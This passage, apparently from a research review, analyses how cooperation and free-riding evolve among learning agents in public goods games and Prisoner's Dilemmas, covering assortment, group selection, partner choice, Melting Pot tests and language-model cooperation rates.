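Two selfish learners usually defected, and only about 6 per cent of pairs reached mutual cooperation. Replacing one of them with a fairness-mediated learner made most pairs cooperate, even when both players began by always defecting. Their payoffs were equal while both defected, so the fairness-mediated learner tried to raise the total and occasionally cooperated. By making its cooperation depend on its partner's, it could reach a strategy that made cooperation the selfish learner's best response.

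McAvoy and colleagues then estimated what each rule earned against itself and against the other after a given number of learning steps, and put these earnings into the replicator equation.

| Learning steps before the comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | The rule that starts out common enough takes over |
| More than about 60 | Fairness-mediated learning takes over |

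When earnings were measured after learning had finished, fairness-mediated learning spread even when only 0.1 per cent of the population started with it. This agrees with the five-player calculation, in which fair agents need enough time to respond before copying takes place. But the fairness-mediated learner also gets its selfish partner to cooperate, which those fair agents cannot do.

Both aims were necessary. A learner that optimized only the total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected, and a learner that optimized only fairness reached equal but low payoffs. Selfish learning could also survive in games where selfish pairs already achieved a high total, such as versions of Chicken in which the players do best by taking turns.

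These results come from pairs, where an agent can withdraw cooperation from a free-rider without affecting anyone else. McAvoy and colleagues note that in a larger group, an agent that stops cooperating punishes all its co-players. Their learners also compared exact payoffs. A reinforcement learner has to estimate payoffs from noisy rewards and might need far more than 60 updates.

### Behavioural tipping among selfish learners

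Behaviour can tip even if every agent is selfish and none is replaced. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* follows 2,500 gradient learners that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the whole population. Each learner cooperates with one probability after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. The difference between the two probabilities, r, measures how strongly the learner reciprocates.

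Suppose each unit of cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. If the partner responds to one more unit with r more units of its own, the agent gets back br, so it gains by cooperating more when r is above c/b, which is one half in the main simulations. In those simulations, agents soon stopped responding to defection with cooperation. The outcome then depended mainly on how many still returned cooperation. If enough did, the rest learned to reciprocate too, and otherwise everyone learned to defect.

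Different learning rates helped because slow learners still reciprocated cooperation when this stage arrived. After that, the rates mattered much less. The researchers switched agents from a varied population to the same sufficiently low rate at this stage, and the agents still came to cooperate. Giving different rates to agents that had all learned at one rate did not prevent them from ending in defection.

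In 500 tests on each kind of population, the researchers disturbed the strategies of some agents after the population had learned to cooperate. Populations with varied learning rates always recovered, while those with a single rate never did. The transition between defection and cooperation was sharper in larger populations. Groups of 10 with the same settings often reached different outcomes, whereas groups of 1,000 nearly always reached the same one.

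How often partners change also affects whether selfish learners cooperate. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) simulated 1,000 selfish learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that gave a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Learners in permanent pairs ended with an average payoff close to 1. When learners changed partners after every learning step, with about 10,000 rounds of play between steps, the average first fell and then rose to 3. The rise depended on strategies that respond to a partner's last move. Russell and colleagues' learners, which drifted to defection when partners switched at random, could not build up reciprocity this way.

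Some agents can also push others across a threshold. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 policy-gradient learners in a Stag Hunt that pays s to each of two stag hunters, 0 to a lone stag hunter and 1 to any hare hunter. Hunting stags pays more than hunting hares only if more than 1/s of the population hunts stags. Populations of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares. Populations of learners that took account of how their opponents were learning settled on hunting stags, and when a mixed population had enough of these learners, the ordinary ones switched to stags too. This is possible because Stag Hunt, unlike the five-player game, gives players no incentive to defect when others cooperate.

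Changing the payoffs can also tip cooperation. Zheng and colleagues describe a public goods experiment with Q-learners in overlapping local groups that varied how much each contribution returns to every player (0.6 in the five-player game). As this return rose, cooperation jumped from none to a moderate level and later from moderate to high. A small change in payoffs could therefore cause a sudden shift that looks like an invasion, even though the types of agent stay the same.

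### Predictions for deep learners

None of these simulations combines deep networks, fixed selfish and prosocial objectives, and copying based on environment rewards. Tennant and colleagues used deep Q-learners but kept the number of each type constant, while the households in Brooks and colleagues' simulation copied fixed strategies.

A population of 30, the size McKee and colleagues used, would be large enough for a useful test. If all the prosocial agents are unconditional altruists, selfish agents should spread even from a single copy, unless chance eliminates them while they are rare. If the others are fair agents that tolerate one free-rider and know who is in their group, selfish agents should earn more than fair agents when there are three selfish agents, but less when there are four. This tipping point is higher than the one fifteenth predicted for a very large population, which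 would be two agents in 30, again because a selfish agent cannot meet itself.

The length of training between rounds of copying is the easiest condition to vary. If the fair agents have no tolerance, frequent copying should favour selfish newcomers, and less frequent copying should eliminate the newcomers. Researchers would need to record both the number of selfish agents and how often the remaining fair agents contribute to distinguish the two kinds of tipping. They could then remove the selfish agents after a collapse and see whether contributions recover.

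## Assortment and group-level selection in population training

When a training scheme forms groups at random, altruists and selfish agents have equally helpful co-players on average, so selfish agents earn 0.4 more by not contributing. But the designer decides who plays with whom and which agents to copy, and changing either can let altruists spread, even though each altruist still loses 0.4 by contributing.

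### Hamilton's rule in the five-player game

Suppose an agent is paired with a co-player of its own type with probability r, and otherwise with one drawn at random from the whole population. Then r measures assortment, from 0 if groups form at random to 1 if the types never mix.

If a share y of the population is selfish, an altruist has 4r + 4(1 − r)(1 − y) contributing co-players on average, and a selfish agent has 4(1 − r)(1 − y). The altruist therefore has 4r more of them, each worth 0.6 to it. It gains 2.4r from better company and loses 0.4 by contributing, so altruists spread if

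2.4r > 0.4, or r > 1/6.

This is an instance of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964 to explain altruism between relatives. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023) states the rule as follows: altruism evolves if rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the donor and r is how closely they are related. In the five-player game, b is the combined gain of the four co-players.

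The condition doesn't depend on the share of selfish agents, so there is no tipping point. When r is above one sixth, altruists spread from any starting share. At r = 0.25, they earn 0.2 more than selfish agents and take about 23 units of time to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. Selfish agents take half as long to grow by the same amount under random matching.

The altruist's own decision also has a threshold of one sixth. An agent with four co-players that places an altruism weight of w on their mean reward values each one's reward at w/[4(1 − w)] of its own, which is one sixth at the threshold of w = 0.4. When a fixed benefit of 3 is split among more players, the required assortment rises to 0.26 for groups of ten and 0.33 for groups of a hundred, but never exceeds one third.

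Assortment also helps fair agents that refuse to contribute when grouped with a free-rider. When 90 per cent of a population is selfish, assortment of 0.25 raises such an agent's chance of meeting four others like itself from one in 10,000 to about one in 90, if partners are drawn independently.

### Two groups and the Price equation

Groups can be assorted even if no rule brings similar agents together. For example, one group might have four contributors and one selfish agent, while another has one contributor and four selfish agents.

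| | Each contributor earns | Each selfish agent earns | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four contributors, one selfish agent | 1.40 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| One contributor, four selfish agents | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average over both groups | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

In each group, selfish agents earn 1 more than contributors, but across both groups contributors earn 0.08 more on average, because most of them are in the group that produces more. On average, 60 per cent of a contributor's co-players contribute, compared with 40 per cent of a selfish agent's. The difference, 0.2, is the assortment r, and 2.4 × 0.2 − 0.4 gives the same 0.08.

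The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price derived, separates the two effects. For groups of equal size, it can be written as

average number of copies × change in the share of contributors = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups.

The between-group term is positive if groups with more contributors leave more copies per agent, and the within-group term is negative if contributors leave fewer copies than their group-mates.

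Suppose each agent leaves one copy, plus one for every unit it earns. The between-group term is then 0.18 and the within-group term is −0.16, for a total of 0.02. Dividing this by the average of two copies per agent gives a rise of 0.01, so the share of contributors goes from 50 to 51 per cent. The share falls within both groups, from 80 to 74 per cent in one and from 20 to 9 per cent in the other, but it rises overall because the more cooperative group now has 13 members and the other has seven.

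This gain depends on how the designer copies and regroups the agents. If the designer keeps each group at five members and copies agents only within their own group, the positive term disappears and contributors decline. If the groups grow freely but never exchange members, selfish agents eventually take over both. If the designer shuffles all 20 descendants into random groups, selfish agents earn more again in the next round. The gain therefore lasts only if the groups compete with one another and the differences between them are continually recreated.

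The 2025 paper *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* points out that some existing machine learning methods divide a population into groups and explicitly imitate group selection, while others replace a weaker agent with a copy of a currently stronger one. In a social dilemma, this replacement favours free-riders unless something else offsets their advantage.

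### The preferences that assortment favours

Hamilton's rule compares agents that always contribute with agents that never do. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked a broader question, namely which preferences selection would favour if agents could have almost any preferences, acted rationally on them and couldn't observe those of others. They considered players who meet in pairs. A type they call *homo moralis* has the utility

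(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x),

where π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against a partner that plays y. The second term is what the agent would earn if its partner acted as it does. The degree of morality, κ, is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent that asks only what would happen if everyone did the same.

Alger and Weibull prove that, under certain conditions, homo moralis with κ equal to the assortment r is stable against any rare newcomer that behaves differently. A population that settles on some other behaviour is open to invasion. A rare newcomer meets its own type with probability r, so if it plays y among residents that play x, it earns (1 − r) × π(y, x) + r × π(y, y) on average. Residents with κ = r already maximise this quantity, so the newcomer can't improve on their choice.

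*Evolution and Kantian morality* (Alger and Weibull, 2016) extended the analysis to groups of any finite size. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) gives a utility function for such groups, in which an agent imagines that each co-player switches to the agent's own choice with probability κ. With this utility, contributing in the five-player game raises the agent's utility by 2.4κ − 0.4, so the agent contributes if κ is above one sixth.

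In some games, a small amount of assortment doesn't threaten a selfish population. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that Alger and Weibull analyse (R = 5, S = 2, T = 7, P = 3), even homo moralis defects until κ exceeds one quarter, so selfish agents are safe below that level. The five-player game also has a threshold because contributing is all or nothing. Where players can contribute any amount and each extra unit costs more than the last, selfish agents are vulnerable at any positive level of assortment.

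Akdeniz and colleagues dispute that selection favours this kind of morality over ordinary altruism. They found that when the model has no equilibrium, there are no payoffs to compare, so the definition of stability can be met by default. They then let agents randomise or take different roles, so that equilibria exist. Depending on how they extended the moral type to these cases, either altruists could invade moral agents wherever the two behaved differently, or every equilibrium among moral agents was also an equilibrium among altruists.

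The dispute matters little in the five-player game, where altruists and homo moralis both contribute once they care enough. Like an altruist, homo moralis doesn't withdraw when a co-player free-rides, because it bases its choice on what would happen if others copied it. Both are equally exploitable in a random group, and only the way groups are matched protects them.

That matching doesn't require agents to recognise one another. Alger and Weibull give the example of business students who choose partners after graduation. If 40 students in a class of 100 adopt new values from a teacher, and half of all partnerships are between classmates, the assortment is about 0.2, although nobody can see anyone else's values. A designer could get a similar effect by placing copies of an agent in the same pool as the original and forming most groups within pools, while still considering the whole population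 when choosing which agents to copy.

### Evolving a reward for other agents' success

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tested both assortment and selection on group results with deep reinforcement learners. They trained populations of 50 agents in Cleanup and Harvest, drawing five at a time for 1,000-step episodes. The agents could fine one another at the same rate as in Hughes and colleagues' experiments.

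Each agent learned from its environment reward plus an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus or penalty from a small neural network called the reward network. At every step, this network did the following:

1. It took a running total of each player's recent rewards, with the agent's own total listed first. Each total kept 97.5 per cent of its value from one step to the next.
2. It passed these five totals through two hidden units. Each unit computed a weighted sum plus a constant and replaced negative results with zero.
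3. It added the two results together, using another pair of weights, to give the intrinsic reward.

An evolutionary process called population-based training set these weights. It replaced less successful agents with copies of more successful ones and made small random changes to the weights and to settings such as the learning rate. It measured success by a slow-moving average of environment reward, excluding intrinsic reward. Each copy also inherited the original's learned policy. A new copy had to train for 4 million steps before it could be replaced or copied, which gave its preferences time to affect its behaviour.

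Wang and colleagues compared random groups with groups matched by cooperativeness. To form the matched groups, they ranked the agents and put those of similar rank together. In Cleanup, they ranked agents by how many steps each had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, they ranked them by how far each agent's return had fallen below its group's average.

| Groups | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
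|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Matched | None | No better | No better |
| Matched | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One shared by the group | Very high | Very high |

In Harvest, agents collect a return of about 400 if they all take apples as fast as they can. The two successful arrangements performed about as well as the inequity-averse agents that Hughes and colleagues had tuned by hand.

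Separate networks fail in random groups, which fits the replicator calculation. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that such networks tend to evolve selfishly.

Matching did nothing without reward networks, probably because an agent that cleans gets better co-players only in its next episode, whereas the learning algorithm credits actions with rewards from the same episode. Learning therefore still favoured staying in the orchard. Evolution favoured agents that earned more over many episodes, but without a reward network it could not give them a lasting motivation to clean. Any cleaning habits that a copy inherited would fade as it went on learning.

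### One reward network for the whole group

In the last arrangement, Wang and colleagues kept reward networks and policies in separate populations. For each episode they drew five policies and one reward network that all five agents shared. They selected each policy by its own agent's return and each reward network by the return of the whole group.

When all five agents share a network, they have the same preferences, so assortment by preference is complete and the within-group term in the Price equation is zero. A selfish network can't benefit from agents that use an altruistic one, because the two never appear in the same episode. If the five-player game used this scheme, a network that led everyone to contribute would score 10 and a selfish one would score 0.

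The experiment changed both how networks were assigned and how success was measured, so it doesn't show how much each change mattered. In the five-player game, either change alone would be enough to favor altruists. If all five agents share a network, selecting on individual returns gives the same ranking as selecting on the group's. If the agents have separate networks in random groups but each gets credit for the collective return, an altruist scores 2 more than a selfish agent would in its place. In a grid world, group returns also vary with what the other four agents do, so selecting on them without a shared network might need many more episodes.

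Policies could still compete within a group, since Wang and colleagues copied the policies with the highest individual returns. An agent that was slow to learn from the intrinsic reward might collect more apples than its co-players and be copied more often. This competition didn't prevent high returns, but equality in Cleanup varied during training and was generally lower than in Harvest.

Wang and colleagues also tried networks that used each agent's expected future rewards instead of its recent ones. When shared between agents, these networks beat the baseline but were less stable and usually performed worse than shared networks based on past rewards, probably because agents first had to learn to predict rewards accurately. In Harvest, they also led to more fining.

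The evolved weights differed between the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units had almost no influence, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the units had large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also had to stop one another from over-harvesting.

If this reading of the Cleanup network is right, agents that use it resemble altruists and might keep cleaning for a selfish outsider. Wang and colleagues do not report testing this. Their method kept selfish preferences out of cooperative groups, so the high returns are little evidence of how the agents would treat a selfish learner that didn't use the shared network. They also gave the reward networks perfect information about everyone's rewards, and left noise and deception for later work.

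### Selecting whole groups in 2026

*Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026) uses a similar division of labour between levels. Its agents are *boids*, simple simulated creatures that flock and need resources to survive. The boids in a group share one set of controller parameters and one neural network that governs how individuals mutate. An optimisation algorithm treats each group as a single candidate and favours parameters that work well for the group.

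Part of a group's score is the total its members gain by grazing, minus what they use up. Boids can also pass resources to one another, but the score omits these transfers because they cancel out in the sum. This shows a limit of selecting on group totals, because a group in which a few members live off the others' grazing can score as well as one that shares evenly if both groups produce the same amount.

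Group selection therefore removes free-riding only when free-riding lowers the group's output. In the five-player game, each free-rider lowers that output by 2. In Cleanup, where some agents have to eat the apples, a group can get a high return with a few agents always cleaning and several always collecting, much like the split that McKee and colleagues found among altruists. A designer who cares about the cleaners would have to include equality or the lowest individual return in the score.

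### Agents that choose their partners

Matching agents by a central ranking gives the designer a lot of control, but agents can also create assortment themselves by staying with cooperators and leaving defectors. In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) studied whether selfish learners learn to do this when they know nothing about a new partner.

Populations of 20 Q-learners trained in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1) with 20 rounds per episode. After every round, each agent chose whether to stay with its partner or leave. If either left, both went back into a pool for random re-pairing. Each agent had one policy for its first round with a partner and another for later rounds, when it could respond to the partner's last move.

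With random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect. When they could leave, cooperation eventually reached about 75 per cent, although it took 5 million episodes. The agents' behaviour changed in stages:

- Within 100 episodes, they learned to defect against new partners. Some learned to leave a partner that had cooperated, so that they could exploit somebody else who hadn't seen what they did.
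- By about 100,000 episodes, most of them stayed with cooperators and left defectors after the opening round.
- By 1 million episodes, most had also learned to cooperate in later rounds, either always or in return for cooperation.

The final pattern was to defect against a new partner, stay with that partner anyway, and then cooperate. In one run the paper examines closely, the cooperators ended up paired with one another, and the remaining defectors could exploit only each other.

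The opening defection reduces the payoff from starting a new relationship, but by too little to deter exploitation by itself. A pair that defects once and then cooperates for 19 rounds earns 58 each. An agent that always defects and changes partner every two rounds would earn 60 if every partner forgave its opening defection. Most cooperators already have partners, which protects them because an agent that returns to the pool mainly meets defectors.

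Defecting in the first two rounds would be a stronger deterrent, since the loyal pair would earn 56 each and the agent that moves on after every third round only 44. Russell and colleagues let agents learn separate policies for the first, second and later rounds, and most defected in the first two. But cooperation reached only about 60 per cent after 10 million episodes, which the paper attributes to learning being harder in a larger space of strategies.

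All 20 agents had selfish objectives, so the experiment shows that partner choice can create cooperation without prosocial rewards, but not that prosocial agents will choose cooperative partners. Tennant and colleagues' deontological agents learned to pick defectors as partners because this let them avoid their own penalty.

Leaving, like withdrawing cooperation, is less effective in larger groups. In the five-player game, a contributor that leaves a free-rider also leaves three other contributors. If all four leave together, they still earn 1.4 each and do better only if another contributor joins them. But excluding the free-rider cuts its earnings from 2.4 to 0, which stops its type from spreading by copying.

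In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), agents have more control over who their partners are than in Russell and colleagues' experiment. Each agent has a separate neural network that chooses a partner directly from the rest of the population, based on information about how the others have behaved.

### When selfish agents can fake cooperativeness

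Wang and colleagues say their matched groups rely on honest signals, and note that deep reinforcement learners in these games don't normally have access to any. A selfish agent has a reason to imitate whatever signal gets it into a group of contributors.

Suppose every altruist in the five-player game gives a signal, which a selfish agent fakes in a fraction *q* of its games. Agents with the signal are matched at random with each other, and so are agents without it. If a fraction *a* of the agents with the signal are altruists, an altruist earns 2.4*a* − 0.4, while a selfish agent earns 2.4*a* when it fakes the signal and 0 when it doesn't. Altruists therefore earn more on average if *a*(1 − *q*) is above one sixth, which is Hamilton's rule again, with faking reducing the assortment.

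| Share of selfish agents in the population | Altruists spread if selfish agents fake the signal less than |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 83% of the time |
| 50% | 71% of the time |
| 90% | 33% of the time |
| 99% | 5% of the time |

Even a poor signal of altruism can protect an established population of altruists. A few altruists in a selfish population need a much better signal, because selfish agents that fake it soon outnumber the altruists that give it.

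A selfish agent that gets better at faking the signal earns more than other selfish agents, so both learning and copying would push q upwards. Once selfish agents fake the signal every time, they again earn 0.4 more than altruists and take over. To prevent this, faking would have to reduce a selfish agent's payoff by at least 0.4 more than signalling reduces an altruist's.

Grouping agents by their recent behaviour can make free-riding less rewarding, because an agent has to contribute to look like a contributor. If groups in the five-player game depend on what each agent did in the previous round, an agent that alternates between contributing and free-riding would earn −0.4 when it contributes among free-riders and 2.4 when it free-rides among contributors. Its average would be 1, while steady contributors usually earn 2.

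Wang and colleagues' rankings are less reliable measures of cooperation. If the Cleanup ranking counts cleaning actions instead of waste removed, an agent could raise its rank by firing its cleaning beam where there is no waste. In Harvest, an agent ranks as cooperative if it earns less than its group's average, so a clumsy selfish agent can rank above a skilled one that holds back. A group of equally greedy agents also gets the same scores as a group of equally restrained ones. Matching still worked, but the agents could not learn within an episode that a better rank would bring better partners later.

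Two theoretical papers differ on how much hidden preferences matter. Alger and Weibull's model excludes partner choice and mimicry, since matching follows a fixed process and preferences stay private. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lets players choose their partners, and assortment arises from those choices. It finds that "parochial efficient" types, which favour their own kind and aim for the highest joint payoff, prevail even when players have incomplete information about one another. Deliberate imitation by an agent that keeps learning is a harder problem than incomplete information, and none of the experiments with matched or self-chosen partners has tested such imitation against a fixed prosocial type.

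## Tests that place free-riders in trained groups

Matching rules and shared reward networks protect altruists only while a designer controls who joins the group. Once outsiders can join, the agents have to deal with free-riders themselves. Researchers usually test how well they do this by replacing some members of a trained group with unfamiliar agents and recording what the remaining members earn.

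In most of these tests the trained agents have stopped learning, so the results depend on the policies they learned and only indirectly on their objectives. Suppose five fair agents with α = β = 0.6 have trained together until they all contribute, and a free-rider then replaces one of them. The remaining four would now do better on their own objective by refusing to contribute, but they have never met a free-rider and may have learned to contribute in every round. If so, they earn 1.4 each, as altruists would. If they kept learning, they would stop contributing and earn 0.

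A drop from 2 to 1.4 therefore reflects only the missing contribution, while a drop to 0 means that cooperation has broken down.

### Three kinds of newcomer

The simplest newcomer is a fixed policy that never contributes. Every group faces the same behaviour, so results are easy to compare. This test shows whether the residents can keep producing the public good without the newcomer's help. It can't show whether a defence would change a free-rider's behaviour, because a fixed policy doesn't learn from what the residents do.

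This can reverse the ranking of two groups. Suppose one group in the five-player game has four altruists who always contribute, and the other has four reciprocators who contribute only if the newcomer contributed in the previous round. The table shows roughly what each resident earns per round in a long episode.

| Residents | With a fixed free-rider | With a selfish learner, once it has learned |
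|---|---|---|
| Four altruists | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Four reciprocators | 0 | 2.0 |

Among the reciprocators, a selfish newcomer earns 2 per round by always contributing, 1 by alternating and almost nothing by always refusing. A learner can discover this and start contributing, but a fixed free-rider keeps refusing, which makes the reciprocators look worse than the altruists.

A selfish agent that keeps learning can also find weaknesses that no scripted agent was written to exploit. For example, it can learn how often it can free-ride before the residents respond. But if it fails to exploit such weaknesses, this may be because it trained too briefly or explored too little. If the residents also keep learning, the experiment becomes mixed training, like the experiments of Tennant and colleagues.

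Language models allow a third kind of test, in which the experimenter instructs an agent to be greedy. An early example is the greedy newcomer in GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) in which language-model agents share a fishing lake. Such a newcomer can change its behaviour during the game, without retraining, if the others object or retaliate. It may also follow its instruction only loosely, or yield to an argument that would not affect a reward-maximising learner. A trained newcomer might therefore still exploit a group that restrains an instructed one.

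### Visitors to Cleanup

Melting Pot provides the largest set of tests with fixed newcomers. Willis and colleagues used its versions of Cleanup and Harvest to estimate self-interest levels. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite of more than 50 worlds and 250 test scenarios. Each scenario combines the trained agents with bots they have never met. The trained agents are the majority in *resident mode* and the minority in *visitor mode*. The main score is the trained agents' average return, excluding what the bots earn.

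Cleanup has nine scenarios, all with seven players.

| Trained agents | Bots | What the bots do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Eat apples and never clean |
| 3 | 4 | Clean for much of the time, whatever the others do |
| 3 | 4 | Alternate between cleaning and eating every 200 steps (two scenarios, one starting with each) |
| 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least two others are cleaning |
| 6 | 1 | The same, but always cleans for the first 200 steps |
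| 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least three others are cleaning |
| 5 | 2 | Each cleans when at least three others are cleaning |
| 2 | 5 | Each cleans when at least three others are cleaning |

The scenario with three bots that never clean is the most direct test of free-riding. The four residents have to do all the cleaning, and may return to the orchard to find that the bots have eaten the apples. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four should clean at the same time. Apples would then grow faster than three bots can eat them, leaving some for the cleaners. The residents can also hit a bot with a beam that removes it from the game for 50 steps. This gives them more apples while the bot is away, but doesn't teach it to clean.

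The conditional bots test something different, because a group that leaves the cleaning to them gets no help. With one bot that waits for two cleaners, at least two of the six trained agents must go to the river first. The version that always cleans for the first 200 steps is easier to exploit, but only for that long. (The scenario with five conditional bots has a puzzling description. It says that the cleaning must start with at least three individuals, although there are only two trained agents to start it.)

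In tests where four bots clean unconditionally, the trained agents score best by free-riding. Agapiou and colleagues argue that this is also best for the group, since these bots rarely eat and extra cleaning would be wasted. But some free-riding would raise the score even if every contribution were useful. Suppose k trained agents play the five-player game with bots whose behaviour is fixed. When one of the k agents contributes, it gives up 1 and each of the k, including itself, receives 0.6, so their total changes by 0.6k − 1. This is −0.4 for a single trained agent, 0.2 for two and 1.4 for four. A high score can therefore reflect free-riding when there is one trained agent and cooperation when there are several.

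In *Commons Harvest: Open*, five trained agents share the orchard with two bots that over-harvest. In one scenario the bots also readily fire a beam at other players, and in the other they never do. Agapiou and colleagues' solution is for the trained agents to limit their own harvesting and use the beam to drive the bots away from the patches.

### How selfish and prosocial populations scored

Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version that shared reward equally across the group. They ran each version three times in every world, with a billion training steps per agent. They then scaled the returns in each scenario from 0 for the worst population to 1 for the best.

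Prosocial populations scored lower than selfish ones on average across all the worlds. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial populations did significantly better than agents that acted at random. Prosocial populations also scored highest in the open and partnership versions of Harvest and in grid versions of Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The Cleanup result does not show that prosocial agents resist free-riders, because it averages all nine scenarios, and in most of them the bots do at least some cleaning or will join in. A population that cleans reliably could do well in those scenarios and still earn little when placed with three bots that never clean.

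Prosocial agents had less favourable results in Stag Hunt in the original version of the suite. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), two of the prosocial populations did about as well as their selfish counterparts during training but scored closer to random agents in the tests. The paper's explanation is that they had learned only to cooperate, which left them "exploitable by defectors at test time". The later version changed both the scenarios and the training set-up, so it is unclear from the two results which change made the difference.

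The 2021 paper also measured what the bots earned when they outnumbered the trained agents. Bots usually earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The difference was large in the grid version of Chicken, where the bots' earnings were also slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a prosocial partner to exploit. The paper excluded scenarios with a majority of trained agents from this measure, so it doesn't cover a few free-riders joining a prosocial group.

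Melting Pot's closest equivalent to a newcomer that keeps learning is an exploiter, its designers' term for a selfish agent that trains directly in one test scenario with the same bots it will face in the test. If those bots always clean, the exploiter can learn how best to free-ride on them, but the bots never learn to respond.

In the Cleanup scenario with three free-riding bots, exploiters take the places of the four residents. They did no better there than random agents, even after a billion steps of practice. Selfish learners would be expected to do badly in a public goods game like this, since each exploiter could gain by leaving the cleaning to the other three exploiters. Exploiters were supposed to set the upper limit of the scale, so their low scores distort it. Agapiou and colleagues warn that other populations' scores look artificially high in such cases.

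Coins, a game where taking the other player's coins harms that player, has a similar problem. Random agents did so badly that every trained population looked successful by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate.

The way the tests select agents can also make cooperation fail for reasons unrelated to free-riders. The test fills each place in a group by drawing an agent from the trained population, and it can draw the same agent more than once. Suppose a population of seven contains two agents that specialise in cleaning and five that collect apples. Four residents drawn this way would include no cleaner in 26 per cent of episodes and fewer than two in 68 per cent. Since one agent can't keep up with the pollution in this version of Cleanup, the residents would often fail even with helpful visitors. A population in which every agent both cleans and eats would avoid this problem.

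### Prosocial ability and contest scores

In a later contest based on Melting Pot, 23 teams submitted agents for 51 scenarios they had not seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the best entries were also the most cooperative. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, from a list of 16. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, acting under time pressure, playing as a visitor, and "prosocial newcomers".

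For each entry, their statistical model estimates the probability θ that the entry has each of seven abilities, along with a *base chance* ρ. The expected score is the product of seven factors, one per ability. Each factor is θ if the scenario requires that ability and ρ if it doesn't.

Higher-scoring entries had more of some abilities, but some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions and interacting with prosocial newcomers. Team 1's three entries, for instance, were among the higher-scoring ones, but their reciprocity values were only about 0.42, roughly half their base chance, so a scenario that required reciprocity halved their expected score. Two of Team 4's entries had reciprocity values of about 0.83, close to their base chance, so the same requirement made almost no difference to their expected score.

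Higher-scoring entries also had a higher base chance. Because the winner used hand-written rules for each world, Tešić and colleagues suspect that some teams gained their advantage in scenarios where cooperation mattered little. This is plausible, but the model's form partly builds in the link between score and base chance. In a scenario that requires only one of the seven abilities, six of the seven factors are the base chance. With no requirements, the expected score is ρ⁷, which is 0.32 for a base chance of 0.85 and 0.15 for one of 0.76. Any entry that did well in most scenarios, for whatever reason, would therefore get a high estimated base chance.

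The analysis also can't separate the abilities most useful against free-riders from other abilities. Ostracism and partner choice appeared in exactly the same scenarios as time pressure, and sanctioning in the same ones as teaching, so Tešić and colleagues had to treat each set as one ability. They recommend that future contests label scenarios in more detail and avoid such overlaps. They also discarded every label that wasn't associated with lower scores, so the remaining seven don't fully measure cooperation.

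### Language models that meet free-riders

Experimenters don't usually train language-model agents during these games, but the agents can still respond to a free-rider because each round's prompt includes a description of the game and a record of earlier rounds. In the three-player public goods game of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), for example, the prompt contains the rules, worked examples of payoffs and everyone's past choices. Without this record, the model would have no memory of the free-rider.

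*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) adapted GovSim to study pairs of agents in a repeated public goods game and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A language model played with a partner that either always cooperated or always defected. The model saw both players' moves after each round and kept notes on the last three rounds. Backmann and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025. They described the games both neutrally and in three moral contexts, such as partners who had signed a contract to report their earnings honestly. They didn't tell the models what goal to pursue.

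They report each model's average cooperation rate, m, and how often its move matched the opponent's previous one, o. Because one opponent always cooperated and the other always defected, these two averages give an estimate of the model's cooperation rate with each. It is about m + (o − 0.5) with the cooperator and m − (o − 0.5) with the defector. The next table gives these estimates for the moral contexts, with both games combined. The estimates are rough because o leaves out the first round and some games ended early.

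| Model | Average cooperation | With a cooperator (estimate) | With a defector (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 79% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 76% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | 82% | 30% |
| o3-mini | 47% | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 43% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15% | 26% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 14% | 2% |

GPT-4o-mini behaved much like an unconditional altruist and Qwen3 like a selfish agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to a reciprocator. In the neutral games, its estimated rates were lower but just as far apart, at 60 and 8 per cent. The opponent's behaviour was also the most important predictor of Claude's cooperation in a statistical model. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the type of game and the contract context mattered more. DeepSeek-R1 responded clearly to a defector in the public goods game but defected against everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

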